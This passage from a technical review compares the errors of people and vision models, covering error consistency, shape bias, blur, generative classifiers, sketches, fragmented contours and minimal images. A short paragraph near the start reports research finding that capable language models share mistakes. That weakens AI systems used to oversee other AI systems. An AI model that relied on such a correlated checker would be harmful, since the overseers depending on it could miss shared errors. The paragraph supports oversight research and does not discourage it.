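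The shortcut hypothesis also predicts that a network too limited to learn the usual shortcuts will make different errors. BagNet-9 is such a network because it classifies images using patches only nine pixels wide. Its κ with ResNet-50 on silhouettes was 0.14, compared with 0.68 for the small transformer. But on cue conflict images, the two values were almost equal, at 0.44 and 0.48. These results fit the hypothesis but don't settle it, because training on different images or limiting a network's design can also change its accuracy, which by itself lowers the maximum possible κ.

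Shared errors matter for AI oversight because developers increasingly use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, and a model is poorly suited to catching mistakes it would make itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a variant of κ to compare 130 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

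### Matching images by how hard people find them

The 2021 averages combine mild and severe damage, although people and models may make errors for different reasons at each level. Xu and colleagues therefore also used their ranking of distortions by how hard people find them to compare errors.

To make the ranking, they converted each accuracy *a* to log odds, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which stretches out differences near 100%. They then subtracted the average log odds for undamaged images and divided by their standard deviation. People's log odds on undamaged images averaged 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers people to 50% correct, where the log odds are 0, therefore scores −2.14 / 0.28, or about −7.6. Forms of damage that look nothing alike can be equally severe on this scale. For example, one level of blur was about as hard for people as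 one level of high-pass filtering, which does the opposite.

A clustering method divided the conditions into four regimes. Xu and colleagues ranked 31 models in the middle two.

| Regime | Effect on people | Models with the most human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Little or none | Not ranked |
| Near out-of-distribution | Moderate loss of accuracy | Vision-language models and CNNs, ahead of vision transformers |
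| Far out-of-distribution | Severe loss of accuracy | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of CNNs |
| Extreme out-of-distribution | Accuracy at chance | Not ranked |

The paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and vision transformers, but its results and abstract match the table. Xu and colleagues set the extreme regime aside because people are only guessing there. In the reference regime, errors are too rare to conclude much from them.

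The rankings combine error consistency with a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers gave the same wrong answer to images they both got wrong, also corrected for chance. The two measures can diverge. When contrast was very low, people largely agreed on which images they could recognize, but seldom gave the same wrong answer to the others. When the damage was mild, several people more often gave the same wrong answer, and models sometimes gave it too. To rank the models, Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average calculated between people.

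The models still differed in accuracy on images matched for human difficulty. Vision transformers were often more accurate than the other models on mildly damaged images, which could have lowered their consistency with people. CNNs did badly under severe blur, where their κ with people approached zero, as it must for any model close to chance. These differences in accuracy may explain part of both rankings. Training data may explain another part, since the CNNs and most of the vision transformers were trained only on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on much larger collections. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

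None of their 31 models agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Newer models have reached that level on at least one kind of image. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports κ values of 0.54 to 0.59 between people and the strongest frontier models on silhouettes, which is higher than the average between two people but within the range of individual observers. Models and people still differed considerably on LAION-C's artificial distortions, where Li and colleagues found values from 0.15 to 0.45.

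### How precise the estimates are

κ can change noticeably when an observer's answer to a few images changes, so estimates from small experiments are noisy. Klein and colleagues measured this noise by resampling: they drew trials at random from the data, with repeats allowed, recalculated κ, and did this many times to see how much it varied. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials. That is roughly the size of the whole gap between people and models in the 2021 study, whose individual conditions contain 160 to 640 images.

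Averaging over many conditions makes the final scores steadier. When Klein and colleagues resampled the entire 2021 benchmark, people remained more consistent with each other than with any model. The ranking of models was also fairly stable. The original ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the resampled ones, which means that about 94% of model pairs kept their order. But every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours, so large differences, such as CLIP's lead over AlexNet, are more trustworthy than small ones, such as the 0.03 between two versions of ResNet-50. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, any of the top ten models could have been the second most consistent with people.

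Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and images hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Very high accuracy is a particular problem. If one observer gets every image right, the two observers can't share any errors, so κ is exactly 0 however the other performs.

### Why a model that beats people must diverge from them

A model can become more accurate than a person only by recognizing images that the person misses. To see how this affects κ, let *p* be the model's accuracy, *q* the person's, and *r* the share of images that both get right. The formula for κ then becomes

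κ = 2(*r* − *pq*) / (*p* + *q* − 2*pq*)

κ is highest when *r* is as large as possible, and *r* can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies. For a person who is right on 80% of the images, the highest possible κ is 1 if the model also scores 80%. It falls to 0.62 if the model scores 90%, 0.35 at 95%, 0.08 at 99% and 0 at 100%.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* calculates this limit for the whole benchmark. The researchers used the recorded human answers to find the pattern of right and wrong answers that would agree with them best. For an ideal observer that gets 100 images right in some condition, these are roughly the 100 that the most people got right. (The exact ranking gives people slightly different weights, depending on their accuracy.) The researchers repeated this for every possible number of correct answers in every condition and combined the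 results. The highest possible κ was 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the highest possible κ falls as accuracy rises, approaching 0 as accuracy approaches 100%.

This maximum is well above the average of 0.43 between people. Each person makes some errors that others don't share, while the ideal observer fails mainly where people in general fail, so it agrees with each person better than people agree with one another. Its score is also higher because the search used the same answers it was trying to match. No real model is likely to reach 0.674, but the figure shows that models have plenty of room to improve on the benchmark.

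The trade-off also means that a model can become more consistent with people by becoming less accurate. When the researchers blurred the images before giving them to a CLIP model, its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.37 and its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the human average.

The researchers go further and argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not, but this doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Someone who looks at damaged photographs for two seconds each will probably recognize more of them than someone who sees each for 200 milliseconds, and the difference in accuracy will keep the κ between them below 1. Yet both may have the same concept of a dog and look for the same features. A model could likewise beat people by using the same evidence more reliably.

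Images that people recognize but a more accurate model misses are better evidence that the model uses a different strategy. A model that used the same evidence as people, but more reliably, would miss few images that people recognize. In the earlier example, where the model scored 90% and the person 80%, a κ of 0.23 meant that the person recognized 5 of the 10 images the model missed.

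## Blur and the level of detail each side relies on

A model may rely on finer detail than people do and so miss images that they recognize. Blur is a good way to test this because it removes fine detail and leaves coarse form, and the experimenter can calculate exactly how much detail it removes.

### How blur removes detail

Spatial frequency describes how finely brightness varies across an image. Stripes that go from light to dark and back ten times across a picture have a frequency of 10 cycles per image. Adding together enough striped patterns, at different frequencies and angles, can reproduce any picture. Low frequencies carry the rough layout of light and dark, such as the bulk of an elephant against the sky, while high frequencies carry wrinkles, fur and crisp edges.

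Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve, and its standard deviation σ, in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. Broad stripes survive this averaging almost intact, while narrow ones cancel out because light and dark stripes fall under the same bell curve. For a pattern with a frequency of *f* cycles per pixel, the blur multiplies the amplitude (the strength of the pattern) by

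exp(−2π²σ²*f*²)

With σ = 2.5, this factor is one half when *f* is about 0.075 cycles per pixel, or about 17 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide. The blur keeps 84% of the amplitude at half that frequency, but 6% at twice it and 0.2% at three times it.

How fine a pattern looks also depends on its distance from the viewer, so vision scientists count cycles per degree of visual angle. The pictures in the model-vs-human benchmark were about 3 degrees across, so seventeen cycles per picture is about 5.6 cycles per degree.

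### What people can see in a fifth of a second

Human vision also filters what it receives. The contrast sensitivity function describes this filter by giving people's sensitivity to stripes of different widths. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest visible contrast, so someone who needs a contrast of 1% to see certain stripes has a sensitivity of 100 to them. When people can look for as long as they like, sensitivity is highest at around 3 cycles per degree and falls for wider and finer stripes. Fine stripes are hard to see partly because the eye's optics blur them and partly because the retina has a limited number of light receptors.

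Brief viewing shifts the curve towards coarse detail, because fine patterns are hard to see when they change quickly. Donald Kelly measured this in 1979 with moving and flickering stripes. In the formula he fitted to his results, the spatial frequency people see best is proportional to 1/(*v* + 2), where *v* is the speed of the pattern across the retina in degrees per second. Raising the speed from 1 to 4 degrees per second halves the best frequency.

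The appearance and disappearance of a still photograph are mathematically equivalent to a mixture of flicker rates. If the photograph is shown for *T* seconds, most of this mixture lies below 1/*T*, which is 5 cycles per second for the benchmark's 200-millisecond images. A longer view contains slower rates, at which people see fine detail better, so human vision acts much like a low-pass filter in a short glance.

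### Networks depend on a wider band

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues measured which frequencies people and networks depend on by adding noise instead of blur. They converted photographs to grey, reduced their contrast to 20% and added noise in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide, so its highest frequency was double its lowest. If weak noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer depends heavily on detail in that band. The researchers found how much noise in each band lowered accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results.

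Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the pictures into the usual 16 categories. The human curve was one octave wide, as in earlier experiments with letters and stripes, and was typically centred between 28 and 56 cycles per image. The networks' curves were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide, so noise that was too coarse or too fine to affect people could still disrupt a network. Seven bands give only a rough measurement of a curve one octave wide, but the difference between people and networks is large enough that some measurement error would not eliminate it.

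Networks with narrower curves also tended to have a higher shape bias (they more often chose the shape when shape and texture disagreed). Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias among networks, and adding centre and overall sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%. Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's band might also protect it against adversarial images. Their own results gave mixed support, because among adversarially trained networks the more robust ones had wider bands. In later experiments, reported in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), training that biased networks towards the human band instead made them less robust to adversarial images.

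A blur of σ = 2.5 keeps only about 15% of the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and almost none at 56, yet people can name objects in pictures with much stronger blur. This can be reconciled with the human result, because adding noise shows which detail people depend on when all of it is present, while blurring shows whether coarse detail is enough when the rest is gone. The participants in the noise experiment also had unlimited time, which would have helped them use finer detail than a 200-millisecond glance allows.

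### The case for generative models

Most image classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of each label given an image. A generative classifier instead learns how probable an image is given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label that best accounts for the image. Since the nineteenth century, some theories of vision have held that the brain similarly infers what could have caused the pattern of light on the retina. Evidence that generative models make human-like errors would therefore be relevant to how human vision works.

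There is also a practical argument for generative classifiers. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points out that a discriminative model can do well in training by using a few features that happen to predict the label, such as the snow in photos of wolves. A generative model must also learn about the wolves themselves, because it is trained to model the whole image.

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used three text-to-image models as classifiers and tested them on the model-vs-human benchmark. One was Imagen, a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from pictures with the help of a caption. To classify an image, the researchers added noise to it and had Imagen restore it with each of 16 captions, such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took as the answer the caption that produced the restoration closest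 to the original image.

Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, compared with 96% for people, and its error consistency with people was κ = 0.31, the highest recorded for any model at the time. Although it was never trained as a classifier, its accuracy was 71%, close to people's 72%. It did much worse than people on rotated images and on images with only fine detail left.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in Imagen's training was partly responsible. Noise hides fine texture more easily than coarse shape, so a model that learns to remove noise may come to rely on shape. Among the models they compared, those that did better on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.59). They also trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on images with the same kind of noise. When they added noise during testing too, its shape bias was 78%, compared with 21% for the standard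 version.

However, the noise didn't make this network's errors more human-like. Its κ with people was 0.18 and its accuracy was 43%, compared with 0.21 and 56% for the standard network. When the researchers used noise only in training, κ was 0.24, slightly higher than the standard network's, and shape bias was 57%. So noise could explain much of Imagen's preference for shape, but it explains its pattern of errors less well.

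### Blurring the input of a fixed model

Imagen also received smaller images than most of the other models. The researchers shrank every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, the size its base model works with. Each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel, so a row of 64 pixels can hold at most 32 cycles. Shrinking removes any detail finer than that.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* tested whether this step could explain Imagen's results. The researchers took a CLIP model trained on about two billion web images with text and, without changing the model, filtered the benchmark images before giving them to it. They either shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again, or blurred them. They compared the model's answers with those people had given for the same images without this extra filtering.

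| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, no filter | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64×64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, images blurred with σ = 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Just shrinking the images raised CLIP's κ above Imagen's and gave it most of Imagen's shape bias. Blurring did slightly better and closed more than half of the original gap in κ between CLIP and people. Shape bias kept rising as the blur got stronger, but κ peaked at σ = 2.5 and then fell.

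Filtering also raised shape bias and κ for almost all the other models the researchers tried. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 on blurred images without retraining, slightly above the 0.78 that Jaini and colleagues obtained by training a ResNet-50 on noise.

Two results suggest that the gain in κ doesn't only reflect CLIP's drop in accuracy to the human level. Without any blur, the CLIP model in the 2021 benchmark study was about as accurate as people, but its κ was only 0.28. And when the researchers removed coarse detail instead of fine detail, accuracy fell sharply and κ was low. Neither result is a perfect control, since a model can match people's average accuracy while differing from them on individual kinds of damage.

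To find out whether another filter would work better than blur, the researchers used an optimisation program that could adjust the strength of each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency, 12,544 numbers in all. They optimised the filter to make the unchanged CLIP model right and wrong on the same images as the ideal observer from their calculation of the highest possible κ. The optimisation could have kept fine detail, but the resulting filter passed mainly low frequencies.

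The learned filter's κ of 0.38 is probably a little too high. The program had more parameters to fit than the benchmark has images, and the researchers tested the filter on the images they had used to design it. They penalised complicated filters to reduce the risk of overfitting, but acknowledge that overfitting may still explain some irregularities in the result. They also chose σ = 2.5 because it gave the best κ on the benchmark.

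The contrast sensitivity function provides stronger evidence. The researchers used Kelly's formula to estimate this curve for people viewing an image 3 degrees wide for 200 milliseconds. The Gaussian filter that best matched the curve had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the same value that had maximised κ. Filtering the images with the curve itself gave a κ of 0.365. The estimate of the curve didn't use people's benchmark answers, so overfitting can't explain the match.

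The researchers conclude that the filter gives CLIP roughly the image that reaches the visual cortex after a short glance. This may be right, but the contrast sensitivity function describes stripes that are only just visible. Much of the detail in a clear photograph has far more contrast, and people may see it better than the function predicts. The explanation also implies that people with more time to look would resemble a model with less blur. The researchers didn't test this because people would make fewer errors, a larger share of those errors would come from lapses of attention, and people would move their eyes around the image. They also didn't test whether the filter makes CLIP's internal activity more like the brain's.

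### What is left of the generative explanation

The filtering experiment shows that a model can match Imagen's scores without generative training. It doesn't show that shrinking the images caused Imagen's scores, because the researchers changed only CLIP's input.

Shrinking also poorly explains the shape bias of the other two generative models Jaini and colleagues tested. Stable Diffusion received 512-by-512-pixel images and Parti received 256-by-256-pixel images, yet their shape biases were 93% and 92%. Stable Diffusion compresses each image into an internal code before classifying it, though, which may discard some fine detail. The two models' κ values were 0.26 and 0.23, no better than CLIP's. All three generative models had a strong shape bias, but only Imagen, which received the smallest images, made unusually human-like errors. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable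 Generative Classifier* (2025) notes that properties found in diffusion models may not hold for other generative classifiers.

To isolate the effect of generative training, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 versions of one network on the same ImageNet photographs. They varied only α, which set the balance between two training goals. At α = 0 the network learned only to predict labels, and at α = 1 it learned only which images are probable. Every version received the images in the same compressed form, so differences in resolution can't explain the differences among them.

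The most human-like versions on the model-vs-human benchmark had an α of around 0.5 or 0.6, although their κ remained below Imagen's. Shape bias rose with α, and the best mixed versions came close to 0.7. Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human-like vision requires a balance of the two goals. The benchmark is weaker evidence for this at the generative end, because the network at α = 1 had never been trained to assign labels, so its final layer still had random settings. Its poor results therefore can't show that purely generative training is worse. The mixed versions also did best on a separate test of how glossy surfaces look, which was a fairer comparison because the researchers could get judgments from the network's internal activity.

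These results are compatible with the filtering experiment. Generative training can make a network more human-like when everything else stays the same, although a discriminative model can become even more so by losing fine detail. The two methods may work in a similar way. When Chang Ortega and colleagues repeatedly adjusted a cue conflict image to make it more probable under a network with high α, its fine texture faded while its overall shape remained, and the network chose the shape more often.

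### Training on blurred images

Blurring a trained model's input limits the information it receives but doesn't change what it has learned. Training on blurred images can teach a model to use coarse detail, while fine detail remains available to it in sharp images.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained versions of AlexNet on about 40,000 photographs in 16 categories. A version trained only on sharp images failed on strong blur, and one trained only on blurred images did well only near the blur strength used in training. When half of the training images were sharp and half had a blur of σ = 4, the network tolerated a wide range of blur about as well as people did. Starting with blurred images and gradually sharpening them barely helped, apparently because the network lost its ability to use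 coarse detail. An earlier study described in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* likewise found that the benefits lasted only if blurred images stayed in the training set.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, found broader benefits with eight convolutional networks and all 1,000 ImageNet categories. In their strong-blur training, images were equally likely to be sharp or to have a blur of σ = 1, 2, 4 or 8. At σ = 8, detail finer than about 6 cycles per image loses more than half its amplitude, which makes objects harder, but not impossible, for people to recognize.

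These networks became more accurate on 14 of the 19 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, including several kinds of noise that they hadn't trained on. In the 2018 experiments, training on one kind of noise had barely helped with another. The reason for the difference may be that blur training teaches a network to rely less on fine detail, which is what pixel-to-pixel noise damages most. In support of this, Jang and Tong found that units inside the networks came to respond most strongly to lower spatial frequencies. Strong-blur training didn't help with low contrast, fog, frost or snow.

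Yoshihara and colleagues found only a slight increase in shape bias, whereas Jang and Tong's strong-blur networks chose the shape more than 60% of the time. The strength of the blur probably explains much of the difference. Jang and Tong's weak-blur training, in which about 69% of the images were sharp and most of the others were only slightly blurred, also raised shape bias only modestly.

Jang and Tong's networks also agreed better with people across the benchmark and predicted activity in early visual areas of the brain more accurately. But according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, their κ with people stayed well below 0.2, compared with 0.37 for CLIP on blurred images. The comparison between the two methods is unfair because CLIP already had a κ of 0.28 without blurring. Its web training data also contained many blurred photographs, so it had probably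 already learned to use coarse detail.

A network that tolerates blur as well as people do may still not put the parts of an object together the way people do. Yoshihara and colleagues covered alternate squares of each picture with grey, which hides local detail but leaves the overall arrangement visible. People in earlier work had lost little accuracy on such pictures. The networks lost much more, and training them on blur didn't help. Blur training also did little to help them recognize pictures containing only fine detail. Brain recordings suggest that higher visual areas in people respond similarly to an object whether the picture contains only coarse detail or only fine detail. The blur-trained network's responses to the two kinds of picture remained mostly different.

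Yoshihara and colleagues also tested whether a network trained to recognize some objects through blur could recognize other blurred objects. They trained a network on sharp and blurred images of 15 categories, but only on sharp images of the sixteenth. It recognized 19% of the blurred images in that category, compared with 78% in the others. When they withheld blurred images for half of the categories, it recognized only 5% of the blurred images in those categories, about chance. The network had learned some general features that survive blur, but still needed blurred examples of most categories to recognize them reliably.

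## Sketches, fragments and images only one side can read

A line drawing keeps the sharp edges that blur removes, but loses colour, shading and surface texture. People recognize simple drawings easily, so drawings can test whether a network can also recognize objects without most of what a photograph contains. Erasing some of the lines shows how much of an outline people and networks need.

### Drawings with fewer strokes

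In *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) varied the detail in drawings by limiting drawing time. They showed 5,563 people colour photographs of objects from 128 categories, such as lions and banjos, and gave each person 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per sketch. The drawings could not include text, arrows or background. Shorter limits produced sketches with fewer strokes.

Then 1,709 people, about a third of whom had also drawn sketches, guessed what a sample of 8,192 sketches showed, choosing up to five names per sketch from a list of 1,854 objects. The intended name made up 3% of their answers for four-second sketches and 20% for 32-second ones. These figures are low partly because near misses counted as wrong and each extra guess counted as another answer. Even for the sparsest sketches, wrong answers tended to be related to the object, so a few lines often conveyed roughly what kind of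 thing it was.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested 17 vision models by training a simple classifier for each one to name sketches from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were trained on other sketches of the same 128 categories and could answer only with those 128 names, so their accuracy can't be compared directly with people's. The researchers instead checked whether models and people had trouble with the same types of sketch, such as lions drawn in four seconds. They found some agreement, but every model agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. CLIP was among the most accurate models and among the closest to people.

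The study also included drawings by CLIPasso, a program that adjusts a fixed number of strokes until CLIP's internal response to the drawing resembles its response to a photograph. People recognized CLIPasso's drawings about as often as human ones. With 32 strokes, the guesses were also similar to those for detailed human sketches, but with only a few strokes they diverged. This may mean that different lines matter most for CLIP than for people. However, CLIPasso was matching a particular photograph, while the human artists were told to make the category recognizable and use the photograph only as a reminder.

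A network can recognize a sketch from small parts of its outline. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that CNNs recognizing sketches gained little from features larger than 47 by 47 pixels, or about 4 to 5% of the picture. The networks learned how small pieces of line fit together, but mostly within regions of that size. So although a sketch lacks textures such as fur or brickwork, a network can still identify an animal from something like the curve of an ear.

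### Joining the pieces of an outline

Breaking up an object's outline makes local evidence less useful. To see a cup in scattered pieces of its edge, an observer has to work out which pieces belong to the same line, sometimes across wide gaps, and then recognize the shape they form.

In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognize objects from simple solid parts and the way those parts fit together. If so, corners should matter more than the lines between them, because they show where one part meets another. *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception* (Tang and Ley, 2023) describes how he tested this. He erased 25%, 45% or 65% of the outline in drawings of 18 objects and showed people the drawings for 100 to 750 milliseconds. They were worse at recognizing the objects when he erased corners than when he erased the same amount of the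 lines between them.

Tang and Ley ran a similar test on four networks, using regular polygons. The networks had learned from ImageNet photographs and then trained on whole polygons until they identified more than 99.7% of them. Tang and Ley then erased 10% to 70% of each outline, either around the corners or from the middle of each side.

A vision transformer did about equally well whether the shapes were missing their corners or parts of their sides. The other three networks did worse when the sides had gaps, whereas Biederman found that people did worse when the corners were missing. With 30% of the outline removed from shapes ranging from triangles to octagons, ResNet-18 averaged 91% accuracy when the corners were missing and 60% when the sides had gaps. It still recognized every triangle and octagon with broken sides, but almost no hexagons or heptagons. With 70% removed, it called most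 shapes triangles, while ResNet-50 tended to answer "hexagon", much as earlier networks had answered "bottle" under heavy noise.

Networks trained on computer-generated fractals instead of photographs differed even more from Biederman's participants. They performed better when corners were missing and failed sooner when the sides were broken.

Tang and Ley conclude that networks and people process shapes in fundamentally different ways, but they didn't test people on the polygons. Biederman's participants named everyday objects, whose corners show how several parts connect. A polygon has only one part, and identifying it means telling six sides from seven. Missing corners might hinder people less in that task, so the comparison doesn't show whether the results differ because of the observers or the tasks.

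A test may also not require joining at all. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among stray lines. The network was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people on the same kind of picture. But a network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels also scored close to 90%. It relied on short lines with a loose end, which usually meant the outline was open because all the stray lines were longer than a patch.

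The ResNet-50 probably used something else, since it still did well when the experimenters added short stray lines that made the patch-based network fail. It also did well on curved outlines, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines, so it probably had not learned what people mean by a closed shape.

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, designed a more direct test of whether an observer joins fragments. They took photographs of 48 objects without backgrounds, four from each of 12 categories such as cups, hats and bananas. They replaced each object's edges with either short lines that followed the outline or dots that didn't show its direction. Observers who join fragments by continuing them along their direction should recognize objects better from lines than from dots. Neurons in the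 brain's first visual area respond strongly to aligned line fragments.

Twenty-five people saw the lines and another 25 saw the dots. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, as in the Tübingen experiments, and chose among the 12 categories. The pictures became more complete as the experiment went on, from 12% of the maximum number of fragments to 100%. Practice on the sparser pictures doesn't seem to have helped, because ten new people who saw only the fullest fragmented versions scored about the same.

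Most models recognized the original photographs and complete line drawings about as well as people did, but they failed on the fragments. The table gives approximate percent accuracy, calculated from curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results for people and 528 existing models. Chance is 8.3%.

| Share of fragments shown | People | Models without extra training | Models with a newly trained classifier |
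|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21 | 7 | 25 |
| 35% | 52 | 11 | 35 |
| 100% | 83 | 15 | 44 |

For the last column, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, using 120 fragmented pictures at each level. The classifier did about as well as people on the sparsest pictures but improved much less than people did as fragments were added. The models' internal activity therefore held some information about the fragmented objects that wasn't reflected in their usual answers.

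GPT-4o did far better than any other model without extra training and came close to human accuracy. It received the same instructions as people but had no equivalent of the 200-millisecond limit. The researchers had not published the pictures, so it could not have seen them in training.

To look for the source of these differences, Lonnqvist and colleagues trained 514 more models, many of them on small datasets, for a total of 1,038. Models trained on more images did much better with fragments (a correlation of 0.81), while architecture mattered relatively little. Among models trained only on ImageNet, vision transformers did no better on average (31%) than CNNs (32%), even though a transformer can compare distant parts of a picture from its first layer.

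People did clearly better with lines than with dots, and so did the models, though by less on average. Lonnqvist and colleagues call the advantage of lines over dots integration bias. It was larger in models trained on more images and in models that were more accurate on fragments, so the researchers conclude that models learn to join contours from large amounts of data.

The correlation with accuracy partly follows from how the bias is defined. A model that scores at chance on both kinds of picture must have a bias near zero, while a more accurate model can score differently on the two. The lines also contain more information than the dots, so a model could do better on them without joining them, by using which directions are common in each part of the picture. Models with a larger integration bias were also more robust to the damage in ImageNet-C (a correlation of 0.67), but they were more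 accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs to the same degree. Both results may mainly reflect that some models are better overall.

ResNet-18 networks trained on both ordinary and fragmented ImageNet pictures improved on the fragmented test and became slightly worse on full-colour photographs. They also favoured an object's shape over its texture more strongly than a network trained on stylized photographs. Adding complete contour drawings to the training had little effect, so the benefit came from the fragmentation and not just from the change to line art. But training on dots alone also produced a strong preference for shape. A network evidently doesn't need line fragments with a visible direction to learn to use shape, which weakens the case that joining aligned contours produces the preference.

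### The smallest crop that still works

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, removed content from photographs by repeatedly cropping them or lowering their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. The last version people could still recognize is called a minimal image.

Recognition dropped sharply when a minimal image was reduced slightly. If 90% of people recognize the minimal image and 20% recognize the reduced version, the difference, called the recognition gap, is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models that Ullman and colleagues tested on the same crops. They concluded that people use features that are critical for recognition and that the models of the time lacked.

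Funke and colleagues pointed out that people had determined which crops were in the test. They repeated the search with a network in place of the people. Starting with a whole photograph, their program tried smaller and coarser versions and kept the one for which the network gave the correct label the highest probability. It stopped when every further reduction brought that probability below 0.5. On the photographs from the 2016 study, the network's average gap was 0.99.

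That figure isn't directly comparable with the human 0.71. The human gap is a difference in the share of people who were right, and because people don't all fail at the same point, the average drop is gentler. The network's gap is a difference in one model's probability, which can jump from almost 1 to almost 0. In one search for a pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002. The network was also unusual. Funke and colleagues chose a BagNet with 33-pixel patches because it made very small crops easy to analyse.

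Other networks also show sharp drops in recognition. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found many cases in which a network recognized one crop but not another that differed by a single row or column of pixels. These drops were much more common in networks than in people, and often occurred in crops larger than the average human minimal image. Crops chosen because they caused a sharp drop in a network caused only a small drop in people, just as crops chosen for people had produced only a small drop in networks.

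Suppose one observer recognizes a face in crops at least 20 pixels wide and another needs at least 30. If a test compares crops of 20 and 19 pixels, the first observer's recognition drops sharply, while the second fails on both. If it compares crops of 30 and 29 pixels, the first recognizes both and only the second shows a drop. Both observers have equally sharp limits, but a test built around one observer's limit makes the other look insensitive to the change in size.

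One 2016 result survives this objection, which is that people could name the objects in some tiny crops when models couldn't. But the test included those crops because people could recognize them, so the result doesn't show that people are better with small crops in general. The model-vs-human benchmark has a milder version of the same problem, because it leaves out the conditions people find hardest, including any in which only models can recognize the objects.

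### Images that only a network can recognize

Researchers have also searched for pictures that networks recognize and people don't. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories. A program hid one pixel at a time, always the one whose loss least reduced the network's confidence in its original answer, until only 5% of the pixels, or about 51, remained.

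The networks lost almost no accuracy on the dot pictures. A ResNet-18 scored 95.2% on whole pictures and 94.8% on dot pictures, without any training on the latter. Four people who classified 100 of the dot pictures averaged 19.2%, compared with about 94% for people on whole photographs in earlier work. They still did better than chance (10%), perhaps because blue dots suggested the sky behind an airplane or the water around a ship.

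Like the minimal images, these dots were selected for one observer. When the program chose them for one ResNet-18, a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random start recognized only 25.8% of the pictures. The dots therefore don't reveal a way of seeing that networks share and people lack. They also don't show that the first network relied only on those pixels in the whole photograph, which may have contained many other sets of pixels that were enough for recognition.

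Carter and colleagues argue that the dots contain real regularities of the dataset, because new networks trained only on dot pictures reached about the same accuracy as networks trained on whole pictures. But the program kept the pixels that supported the first network's answer, so the new networks may instead have learned to recover that answer from the arrangement of the dots.

Dots chosen at random can't leak the answer in this way, yet networks trained on them still reached 50 to 54%, which shows that a few dozen pixels of a small photograph contain a lot of usable information. The researchers didn't test people on random dots.

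In larger ImageNet photographs, the surviving pixels often lay outside the object. The Inception v3 network could identify a pizza mainly from pixels on the plate and table, and a traffic light from pixels in the sky, much like the network that identified wolves from snow. On average, it needed about 9% of a picture to be at least 90% confident. Deleting a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing made CIFAR-10 networks depend on larger parts of the picture. It also raised one network's accuracy on corrupted images from 69% to 75%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points.

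Carter and colleagues left the remaining pixels unchanged, whereas Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed the whole picture. A normal adversarial example fools a network with a change too small for people to notice. Borji made changes large enough to ruin the picture for people while the network still classified it correctly. His program adjusted the pixels over 60 steps to keep the network's error low, and kept the picture at least a set distance from the original after each step. That distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. At a distance of 16, the change was about as large as the content of a CIFAR-10 picture.

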